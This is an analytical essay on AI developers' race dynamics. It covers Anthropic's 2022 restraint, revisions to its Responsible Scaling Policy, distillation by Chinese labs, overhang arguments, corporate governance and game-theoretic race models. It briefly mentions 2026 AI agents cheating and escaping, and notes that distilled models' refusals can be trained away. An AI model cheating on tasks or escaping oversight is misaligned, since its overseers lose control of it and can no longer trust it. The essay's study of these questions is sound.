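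Amodei's plan also depended on OpenAI releasing the model slowly, which he could not ensure. OpenAI scaled up quickly, as he had argued it should, but without the long delay that was supposed to make this safer. In June 2020, weeks after publishing the GPT-3 paper, it announced that it would let other businesses build products with the model.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

*Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that Anthropic had finished training the first Claude by the summer of 2022, and that it was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Amodei feared that releasing it would set off a race, so he chose to wait while Anthropic kept testing it internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway.

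Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it wasn't totally clear-cut. In a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, he said "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

The dates make "a few months" plausible. Anthropic trained this Claude in the spring of 2022, only about half a year before ChatGPT's release, and would have needed some time to turn the model into a product. Anthropic released a version of Claude in March 2023.

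Anthropic's restraint is the best evidence that a careful developer will give up a great deal to avoid accelerating a race. It is also fairly good evidence that one company's restraint doesn't delay the others for long. But Anthropic's founders had helped to build the competitor that made their restraint short-lived, because they had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI and ChatGPT ran on a successor to it.

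Anthropic may have put pressure on OpenAI even without releasing anything. In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (The Atlantic, 2023), Hao and Charlie Warzel reported that OpenAI's leaders rushed out ChatGPT after rumours spread that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, more than a few months might have been gained had Anthropic not been a competitor at all. But OpenAI's leaders had other reasons to launch a chatbot, and nobody knows how long they would have waited.

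### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Some of Anthropic's early supporters thought its restraint was a policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, said Amodei had given him the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen, who talked to Amodei in October 2022, understood the policy to be that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would sell only the second-best and wait for another company to move first.

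Claude 1 and Claude 2 fitted this description. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. Anthropic advertised that Opus, the largest version, beat its peers on most common tests. Critics accused the company of going back on its word.

The two sides disagreed partly about what would count as a promise. In a discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call*, an April 2024 defence of the release, one participant mostly accepted that senior staff had privately told safety researchers that Anthropic would stay at or behind the frontier, although nobody had quotations. The same participant did not think Anthropic had violated its deployment commitments. Another person asked Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and reported that it said no.

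Anthropic's pitch to potential investors had sounded quite different. A pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023 described a plan to spend $1 billion on a model ten times as capable as the best AI of the day. In it, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Branwen pointed out that a company could get that far ahead without breaking the supposed policy if it kept its best models private and released them only when a competitor threatened to overtake it. This reading is ingenious, but investors asked for a billion dollars don't usually expect the company to sell a product worse than its competitor's.

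The matching accounts from Moskovitz and Branwen are decent evidence that Amodei gave people this impression. They don't show that he made a firm commitment, and no written one has become public. Carlsmith thinks breaking a promise would be bad, but he distinguishes that from a sincere reluctance that other considerations later outweighed. He thinks Anthropic's costly restraint in 2022 shows its reluctance was sincere at the time.

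The release of Claude 3 itself probably had little effect on the pace of AI, since GPT-4 was a year old and Claude 3 was only somewhat better. But the field lost a company willing to stay slightly behind the leading models, and that willingness would have mattered much more once Anthropic was able to lead.

### At the top in 2026

By late 2026 Anthropic was releasing some of the most capable models in the world. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index earlier that year with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162.

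On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), gave it a record score of 174, above the earlier trend. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's, which Epoch by then put at 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point gain equalled roughly four months of progress at that rate.

Eight days after the release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was about level with it. Which model leads also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, and called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch gave six models some of its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects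 of an employee.

OpenAI can't have developed GPT-6.2 Astra in response to Fable 5.2, because training a frontier model takes much longer than eight days. If Anthropic had cancelled Fable 5.2 at the last minute, the public frontier would have reached the same level about a week later. But OpenAI knew long before November that Anthropic would release a strong model. A company that expects a good competitor will spend more and hurry more, and we can't measure that effect from release dates.

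Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, and weighs this against a leader's greater influence on its rivals. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission, and that it has surely made mistakes, but he thinks its record vindicates the strategy. He doesn't estimate, even roughly, how much Anthropic has sped AI up, so it is hard to see how the record could show that the influence was worth the acceleration.

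Coxon was harsher when he resigned. In a post that Fortune quoted, he wrote that people at Anthropic know how serious the dangers are but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no competitor would be as responsible. He is one former employee, and others there may not all think this way. But anyone who does believe their rivals would be less responsible has a strong reason to move faster whenever one gets close.

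The effect on capital is harder to assess. Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion by the time of Perrigo's profile. Its defenders suggest that some of this money would otherwise have gone to less careful developers, perhaps including Google's own AI projects, since Google was one of the investors. Critics doubt that Anthropic ever made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Investors who back two competitors usually fund more chips in total than if they had backed one, so Anthropic probably brought more new money into AI than it diverted from other developers.

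### Learning from a competitor's answers

Even a developer that publishes nothing can help its competitors if they distill its models, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model on its answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to make a model that good from scratch. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

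On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), found disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An unnamed American official said the US government considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have reasons to slant their answers, since the American government wants to restrict its rivals and Chinese developers want credit for their own work. The accusation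 is good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale, but it doesn't show how far behind the Chinese models would be without it.

There is some indirect evidence that Chinese developers have had help. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but acknowledges that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. If computing power were all that mattered, the gap between the models should be larger. Distillation could explain why it isn't, but so could better algorithms or the research that Western companies and universities publish.

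Moonshot makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that was only 93 days behind Claude on Raschka's measure. If Moonshot depends heavily on American models, then careful developers who justify their work by saying that others would build powerful AI anyway are partly responsible for how close behind some of those others are.

Anthropic couldn't fix this by itself, because if it withdrew Claude, other companies could still distil GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about as good. If all the American frontier developers kept their best models private, their followers might fall much further behind, but the developers would lose most of their income. They can ban suspicious accounts and hide some of their models' reasoning, which makes distillation more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

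Distillation also spreads capabilities more reliably than safety. A model trained on Claude's answers may pick up some of Claude's habits, including its refusals. But it doesn't come with the separate classifiers that screen Claude's conversations, or with Anthropic's checks on its customers. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the refusals away.

### Would others have made the same advances within months?

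The most common defence of careful developers is that AI would have advanced almost as fast without them. This is easier to believe of recent advances than of early ones. In November 2026 a competitor matched Anthropic's best public model in about a week. In 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few months after Anthropic decided to wait before releasing its own chatbot. But in 2020 few organisations were trying to build anything like GPT-3, and Google's leaders did not fully commit to such models until more than two years after OpenAI published the method.

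The defence therefore gets stronger as more developers join the race, and careful developers helped to increase their number. It works fairly well for Anthropic's decision to release a particular model in 2026, but badly for scaling up GPT-3 in 2019, when the people involved had much more influence over whether there would be a race.

### Would later progress have been more sudden?

Some defenders think faster progress early on made AI safer. Chips keep improving whether or not anyone trains large models on them. If developers held back for years, whoever started again could use far more computing power at once, and models might go from harmless to dangerous too quickly for anyone to react. People call this unused capacity a compute overhang or hardware overhang. Altman used the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), writing that a shorter wait for AGI with a more gradual transition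 seemed safest.

Christiano, who worked with Amodei on human feedback at OpenAI, went further in early 2023. He thought the effect was real, and he guessed that avoiding an overhang had done more good than all the extra safety work people would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. He was partly judging the consequences of his own research, but he knew the field well.

Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 40% a year regardless of what AI companies do. After a five-year delay, the same budget would buy about 5.4 times as much, which is the size of the overhang. According to Anthropic, the computing power used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year in the mid-2010s, mostly because developers were spending more. At that rate, a factor of 5.4 is about nine months of growth. The world would gain five years and then lose about nine months of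 them in a sudden jump, which seems worthwhile.

The jump could be larger if developers also increased their budgets enormously when they resumed, but somebody would need to have made the chips. Nvidia increased production and Microsoft built new data centres largely because AI companies were buying so much, and Altman himself tried to persuade investors in the United Arab Emirates to pay for new chip factories. Racing to use up an overhang also leads people to make more hardware. The overhang argument would be much stronger if the supply of chips did not depend on demand from AI.

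Early scaling has not yet produced a gentle transition. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The overhang argument, that progress might have been even more abrupt after a long delay, is plausible but almost entirely theoretical, and there is little evidence either way.

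### Did safety researchers need better models?

The remaining defence is better supported. Researchers could not have used GPT-2 to study the cheating and escapes of 2026's agents. If Amodei is right that even the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about serious misalignment, speeding through earlier models lost little useful research time.

However, reaching models worth studying sooner doesn't by itself give researchers more time to study them. Suppose models become worth studying in 2024 and dangerous in 2028, leaving four years for research. If faster early progress makes both dates a year earlier, researchers still have four years, but governments have one year less to prepare. Researchers gain time only if developers slow down once the models worth studying arrive.

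Amodei's view is also in some tension with Anthropic's 2023 argument that safety research already needed large models. Both can be right if the early work was mostly preparation, such as developing methods and training people to use them. But on Amodei's account, an extra month is worth far more now than when his team built GPT-3, and Anthropic has been setting the pace during the period when losing time does the most harm.

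## How competition changes the careful developer

People who argue for a careful developer usually describe the company its founders intended to build. But that company has to spend years raising money, hiring people and keeping up with rivals. If these pressures make it as careless as its rivals, it will have added to the competition without making anything safer.

This can happen even when a developer acts in good faith. Frontier models cost so much that a developer needs outside investors, who want a return. To provide one, it has to sell models that customers prefer to its rivals', and its success then pays for a larger model that needs even more investment. Money already spent shouldn't affect whether a company continues, but it leaves the company with contracts, data centres and teams that are worth little if the company stops.

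The staff also change, because people who object to a company's direction tend to leave, and fewer remain to object the next time. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. He may have made Anthropic more careful, but OpenAI lost a senior critic.

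Those who stay usually own shares. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that the senior employees who drafted Anthropic's safety policy are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars each. This wealth can bias even employees who aren't greedy. Anthropic matches its employees' donations to charity, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the matching led to $2 billion in non-cash charges in one quarter. An employee who plans to give the money away can sincerely think that the company's success will do a great deal of good, and that bias is harder to notice than greed.

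The argument that others will build powerful AI anyway also gives developers an excuse for each further step. Suppose AI already creates a 10% risk of catastrophe, and every developer allows itself to raise the existing risk by a tenth. The first release raises it to 11% and the second to 12.1%. After ten releases the risk is about 26%, yet each developer can truthfully say that it added little to the existing risk.

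### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic tried to rule out this excuse in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it said it would judge the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI. It explained in a footnote that it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom, and that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

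The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American government's rules for handling dangerous germs. Higher levels required stricter safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It would test a model in training each time its effective compute grew fourfold. If the model reached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training it. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

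Anthropic could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to protect its mission. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) called the commitments its "current best guess" and expected to revise them.

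So Anthropic could always have revoked the promise, but it encouraged people to take it seriously. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its policy and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

A year later, in October 2024, Anthropic made the exception much wider in version 2. It might now lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little risk, the excuse it had rejected in the footnote. If it lowered them, it would have to admit how dangerous AI had become and press the American government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy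 models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's clause of April 2025 was narrower in some ways. It applied only if a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce any adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them. And if two companies promise to be slightly safer than the worst competitor, a reckless third company can lower the standards of both.

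### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which removed the promise to pause. Anthropic argued that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. It said that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

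Anthropic also gave a more practical reason. It had never fully defined the safeguards for its highest levels, and some of those it had in mind might be impossible for one company to achieve. For instance, the research organisation RAND had judged that nobody could yet protect a model's weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined those levels loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

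Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself would follow those recommendations only under certain conditions.

The collective argument is a reasonable case against promising to pause in every situation, but a weaker one against a short pause by a developer with a comfortable lead.

### The promises that depend on rivals

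Anthropic replaced the general pause promise with three conditional commitments, in an appendix about competitors. They are the same in version 3.4, the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay AI development and deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
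| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall safety | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

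Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because AI was doing the research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, which suggests the threshold could be near, although Anthropic's definition is stricter than METR's comparison.

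The first commitment is the most valuable, because it requires Anthropic to use a lead over its competitors to improve safety. But in late 2026 Anthropic had no clear lead, at least in public models. The second was no more likely to apply, given that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received poor grades for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's index.

Anthropic is most likely to find itself in a close race with at least one careless competitor. In that situation, none of the three commitments would make it stop, however dangerous its next model looked.

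Anthropic partly addressed this on 2 April 2026 in version 3.1, which added that the three commitments do not prevent the company from pausing in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This promise is not binding, but it has some value, and by the end of the year Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

Version 3 also requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if the argument that rivals are just as dangerous plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic must then also explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. For other reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can decide by themselves.

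### Did Anthropic break its word?

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it since February 2025. He thinks the old rules were harming Anthropic's judgement. If the company had declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, they would have required a pause or slowdown that could have damaged it badly. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were not that capable, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted it to be able to describe a risk honestly without having to pause or slow down for doing so.

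He also doubts that a lone pause would alarm anyone. He expects the evidence of danger to stay ambiguous for a long time, as it did with biological weapons. He thinks that if Anthropic paused during that period, it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a pause could be right in other circumstances and has written a private document describing them.

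Karnofsky's account is also some of the best evidence for the objection he is answering. He is a senior Anthropic employee, and he reports that what the company stood to lose by stopping was putting pressure on its assessment of danger. Removing that penalty relieves some of the pressure, but Anthropic still earns more if it concludes that a model is safe enough to sell.

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to admit, before the promise took effect, that it would not keep the promise, but he still thinks the company broke its word. People had relied on the commitment when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and employees had used it to answer critics. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast,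 like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens.

Hubinger replies that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that Anthropic would never move them. But Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes that the company's early text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Given these admissions, it is fair to say that Anthropic benefited from a promise that was weaker than it sounded.

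Anthropic may still have been right to drop its old policy. Habryka, one of the harshest critics, thinks it was, because the policy was unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims, but he also thinks people should hold Anthropic accountable for having made it. Dropping the policy makes Anthropic's next promise less credible, including any promise it might make to rivals as part of a joint slowdown. Mowshowitz wants the company to call its new commitments "intentions".

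Williams and Freund sided slightly with Anthropic. They thought its choices were to keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for careless rivals, or drop it openly. They preferred the last, because a company that planned to use the exception would have a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. But they also thought the public promise had given the company more to lose by releasing an unsafe model, and that admitting unacceptable danger in a risk report would alarm people less than a pause would.

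They suggested easy promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval for any model above a certain level of capability. The collective argument doesn't explain why Anthropic left these out, since neither would let a careless competitor set the pace.

### Can Anthropic still afford to stop?

In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and its amended filing of 2 November shows how much it now has to lose. Nolan reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, largely because Anthropic had to rent extra computing power at short notice. Price cuts and discounts reduced quarter-over-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million.

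The filing also disclosed about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. This comparison exaggerates the burden because Anthropic is growing so fast, but the company now needs much of that growth to pay for its commitments.

Anthropic could still afford a short pause. If it stopped training new models, lost half its revenue to competitors and kept all its current costs, it would lose about $9 billion a quarter. The $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September would cover about four years of such losses. It could also use the computing power freed from training to serve customers. But its costs will rise as its long-term contracts take effect, so a pause of several years would be far harder to survive than one of several months.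 Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its finances to support a pause, but version 3.4 of the policy does not include that promise.

Anthropic's sale of shares raised more money and added investors who benefit from its growth. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the amount Anthropic expected to keep at about $117 billion, including proceeds from a simultaneous private sale. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment to Anthropic and offers to help finance it, bought about $1 billion of shares. Google, which is both a supplier and a competitor, bought about $10 billion. If Anthropic slows down, a supplier that owns shares loses both sales and share value.

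### Who could make it stop?

Anthropic has three main defences against investors who might put profit above safety. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on most other matters through a company that holds a single special share (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026).

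Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which they can do without losing their joint majority. That majority ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

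| Arrangement | What it protects against | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Pressure on directors to consider only profit | Directors deciding that growth serves the mission |
| The Trust's power to elect directors | Investors choosing the board | Trustees being too trusting or poorly informed |
| The founders' 50.1% vote | Takeovers and shareholder revolts | The founders themselves changing |

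The founders' vote would give Anthropic's leaders extra voting power for the first time and is meant to insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, observes that it could protect long-term research from demands for quick profits but also concentrates authority in a small group.

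This is a good defence if the founders are the people most committed to safety. If their commitment has weakened, only the Trust and the board it elects are well placed to stop them, and an amendment could change the Trust's powers. Mowshowitz sees little reason to rely on the Trust, given its membership and Anthropic's past conduct. None of the three arrangements deals with pressure from customers, suppliers or employees, who can hurt the company without voting.

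### What happened to OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 with the strongest formal protection, because it was a nonprofit with no shareholders. Its leaders soon concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted. In 2019 they set up a company under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could make up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

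In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The directors had the legal right to remove him, but they could not use it without risking the company. The episode shows that a legal right may give a board little power when staff, investors and suppliers all want the opposite. It doesn't show that any safety-minded board would fail, because these directors had explained themselves badly and some employees thought they were wrong.

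In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that proposal in May 2025, after public criticism and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. A safety committee chaired by Kolter can stop a release.

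Anthropic has changed its legal form much less than OpenAI, since it has been a public benefit corporation from early on. But the two companies now have similar structures, in which investors supply the money and a body with a duty to the mission chooses most or all of the board. OpenAI's founders gave up more to reach this structure, although its nonprofit still has more formal control than critics feared in 2024.

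### Stands that cost something

Careful developers sometimes give up something valuable, so competition doesn't always determine what they do. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, which probably cost it billions of dollars. In September 2025 it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, and Amodei later said this had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. That decision also benefited Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from Claude.

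The best-known case is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In 2025 the department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. It later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Amodei an ultimatum on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy.

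Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label that could also cost it business with defence contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued in March.

The contract was small next to Anthropic's revenue, which was about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, going by the growth rate in Nolan's report. The threat to Anthropic's other business was much larger, and Amodei could not have known how it would end. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend, and revenue more than doubled in the next quarter.

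Anthropic refused the work even though a competitor was ready to take it and Anthropic could have argued that its own engineers would handle it more responsibly. This is good evidence against the idea that Anthropic will use "others will do it" to excuse anything. But the dispute was about how a customer could use Claude. Anthropic did not have to train a weaker model or let a rival get ahead, so the refusal is less useful evidence of whether it would slow down in a race.

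Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for the stand. He has more hope that a company will take a particular stand now than that it will keep a promise to take one later. He quotes Yudkowsky, who can recall only one AI leader, Demis Hassabis, who did the expensive safe thing he had promised. By Yudkowsky's account, Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and chose Google, which had agreed to an ethics board, and Google then broke its side of the agreement.

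### Telling adaptation from drift

A company that learns from experience will change its rules, and so will one that finds them inconvenient. Both will say that circumstances have changed. An outsider can learn more by looking at which rules change and when. These are some of the main changes to Anthropic's policy:

| Date | Rules on what Anthropic may build or release | Rules on what it must reveal |
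|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Widens the exception for careless rivals | Adds reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| March 2025 | Adds a threshold for weapons development, but stops promising to define each level's tests in advance | No major change |
| May 2025 | Stops requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | No major change |
| February 2026 | Drops the pause promise | Adds regular risk reports and public safety goals |
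| April 2026 | Notes that other pauses remain possible | Lets the Trust demand outside reviews |
| July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated research | Requires notice of every redaction, but lets fewer employees see the full reports |

Anthropic has mostly loosened the rules on what it may build while tightening the rules on what it must disclose. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that wants to be honest about danger and stay free to compete, rather than one that has stopped caring about safety.

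Anthropic dropped the pause promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind, which counts in its favour. But it relaxed the rule on insiders in the same month that it put the stricter security standard into effect, arguing that the models in question did not justify protection against those insiders. That may be correct, but a company should expect suspicion when it relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it.

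Outsiders can also check whether the company acts on the reason it gave. Anthropic said it couldn't promise to pause because its rivals might not pause. If that was the real reason, it should restore stronger commitments when rivals become willing to match them, and campaign for laws that would make everyone stop. If its rivals agree to stop and Anthropic finds a new reason to continue, the first reason was probably an excuse.

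Outsiders could also judge Anthropic much better if it published, in advance, a list of what would make it pause alone. Karnofsky worries that no list could anticipate every situation, which is a good reason not to make it binding, but not to keep it private. He has said he may adapt his document for publication. If he does, outsiders could compare it with what Anthropic does when one of those situations arises.

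## What happens when every developer reasons this way

Anthropic's rivals can also argue that careful developers should build powerful AI if others will build it anyway. What each developer should do depends partly on what it expects the others to do, so if Anthropic published a list of what would make it stop, its rivals could use that list too.

Suppose five companies each put the risk of catastrophe from their own system at 15% and the risk from anyone else's at 30%. At most one of them can be right. All five still conclude that the world is safer with them in the race, so all five build, even if each would have preferred that nobody did. The argument can't exclude the companies that are wrong, because each developer judges its own carefulness. Governments can use the same argument, which gives a Chinese official who distrusts the United States the same reason to hurry as an American official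 who distrusts China.

If the five companies cared only about avoiding a catastrophe and agreed about the odds, they would have nothing to compete over. They could let the safest company build alone, or agree that none of them should. They race because they disagree about who is careful, or because they want something besides safety, such as money, credit or a say in how people use AI. Better evidence can settle some of these disagreements, but a company that wants to win may need a stronger reason to slow down.

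### Three kinds of race

Imagine two developers that can each race or slow down to do more safety work. The tables below use invented numbers, and higher is better. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs to you are:

| | Your rival slows | Your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow | 6 | 0 |
| You race | 8 | 2 |

Racing is better for you whatever your rival does, and your rival is in the same position. So you both race and get 2 each, when you could have had 6 each. Promises don't help, because each of you would gain by breaking them. A careful developer should therefore look for something that binds both sides, such as a law that fines anyone who races. With these numbers, any fine above 2 units is enough.

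Two developers that expect to meet again might both slow down without a fine if each threatens to race forever once the other races. A developer that cheats then gets 8 units once and 2 in every later round, compared with 6 in every round if both keep slowing. The threat works if each round has at least a one in three chance of leading to another. But it is weakest in the race to superintelligence, where it matters most, because a company that expects to get there first may not expect another round.

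An assurance game differs in one respect. Each developer would rather slow down than race if it were sure that the other would slow down too:

| | Your rival slows | Your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow | 8 | 0 |
| You race | 6 | 2 |

Both developers may still race, because neither wants to slow down alone. If *p* is the probability that its rival slows down, a developer's expected payoff is 8*p* from slowing down and 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so it should slow down when *p* is above one half. It needs confidence in its rival rather than a fine for racing. A careful developer should say publicly that it will slow down if others do, let them check, and go first with steps small enough that it can survive if nobody follows. It cannot justify racing once its rivals are ready to slow down.

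In the last kind of race, your own payoffs are the same as in the assurance game, but your rival wants to race regardless. Your payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Your rival slows | Your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow | 8, 3 | 0, 10 |
| You race | 6, 1 | 2, 5 |

This rival gets more by racing whatever you do. It prefers a race between you (5) to a joint slowdown (3), so it would reject a deal to slow down together. Here others really will build it anyway, and a careful developer has its best case for staying in the race. That developer should also support a government that can make the rival stop. A fine of more than 7 units would be enough, and you would then gladly slow down too. In the meantime, a developer six months ahead of a determined rival can still use much of that lead for safety work.

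### Which race is it?

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy describes managing catastrophic AI risk as a collective action problem, which sounds like a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. But Karnofsky, who led the rewrite that produced the policy, emphatically denied in his 2025 interview with Wiblin that AI is mainly a coordination problem.

Karnofsky accepts the moral reasoning behind the coordination view. He compares it to the reason not to litter, which is that the world would be better off if everyone who thinks like you did the same. But he thinks too many AI developers don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and he suspects that others would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of owning the most successful business in history. He expects they would celebrate if Anthropic left. He thinks competing with them is no more a betrayal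 than fighting off tigers in the wilderness.

The policy and the interview are compatible if "collective action problem" just means a problem that no company can solve alone. Karnofsky agrees that no company can, since he thinks reaching a low level of risk requires rules for everyone. But he denies that most developers would slow down if the others did.

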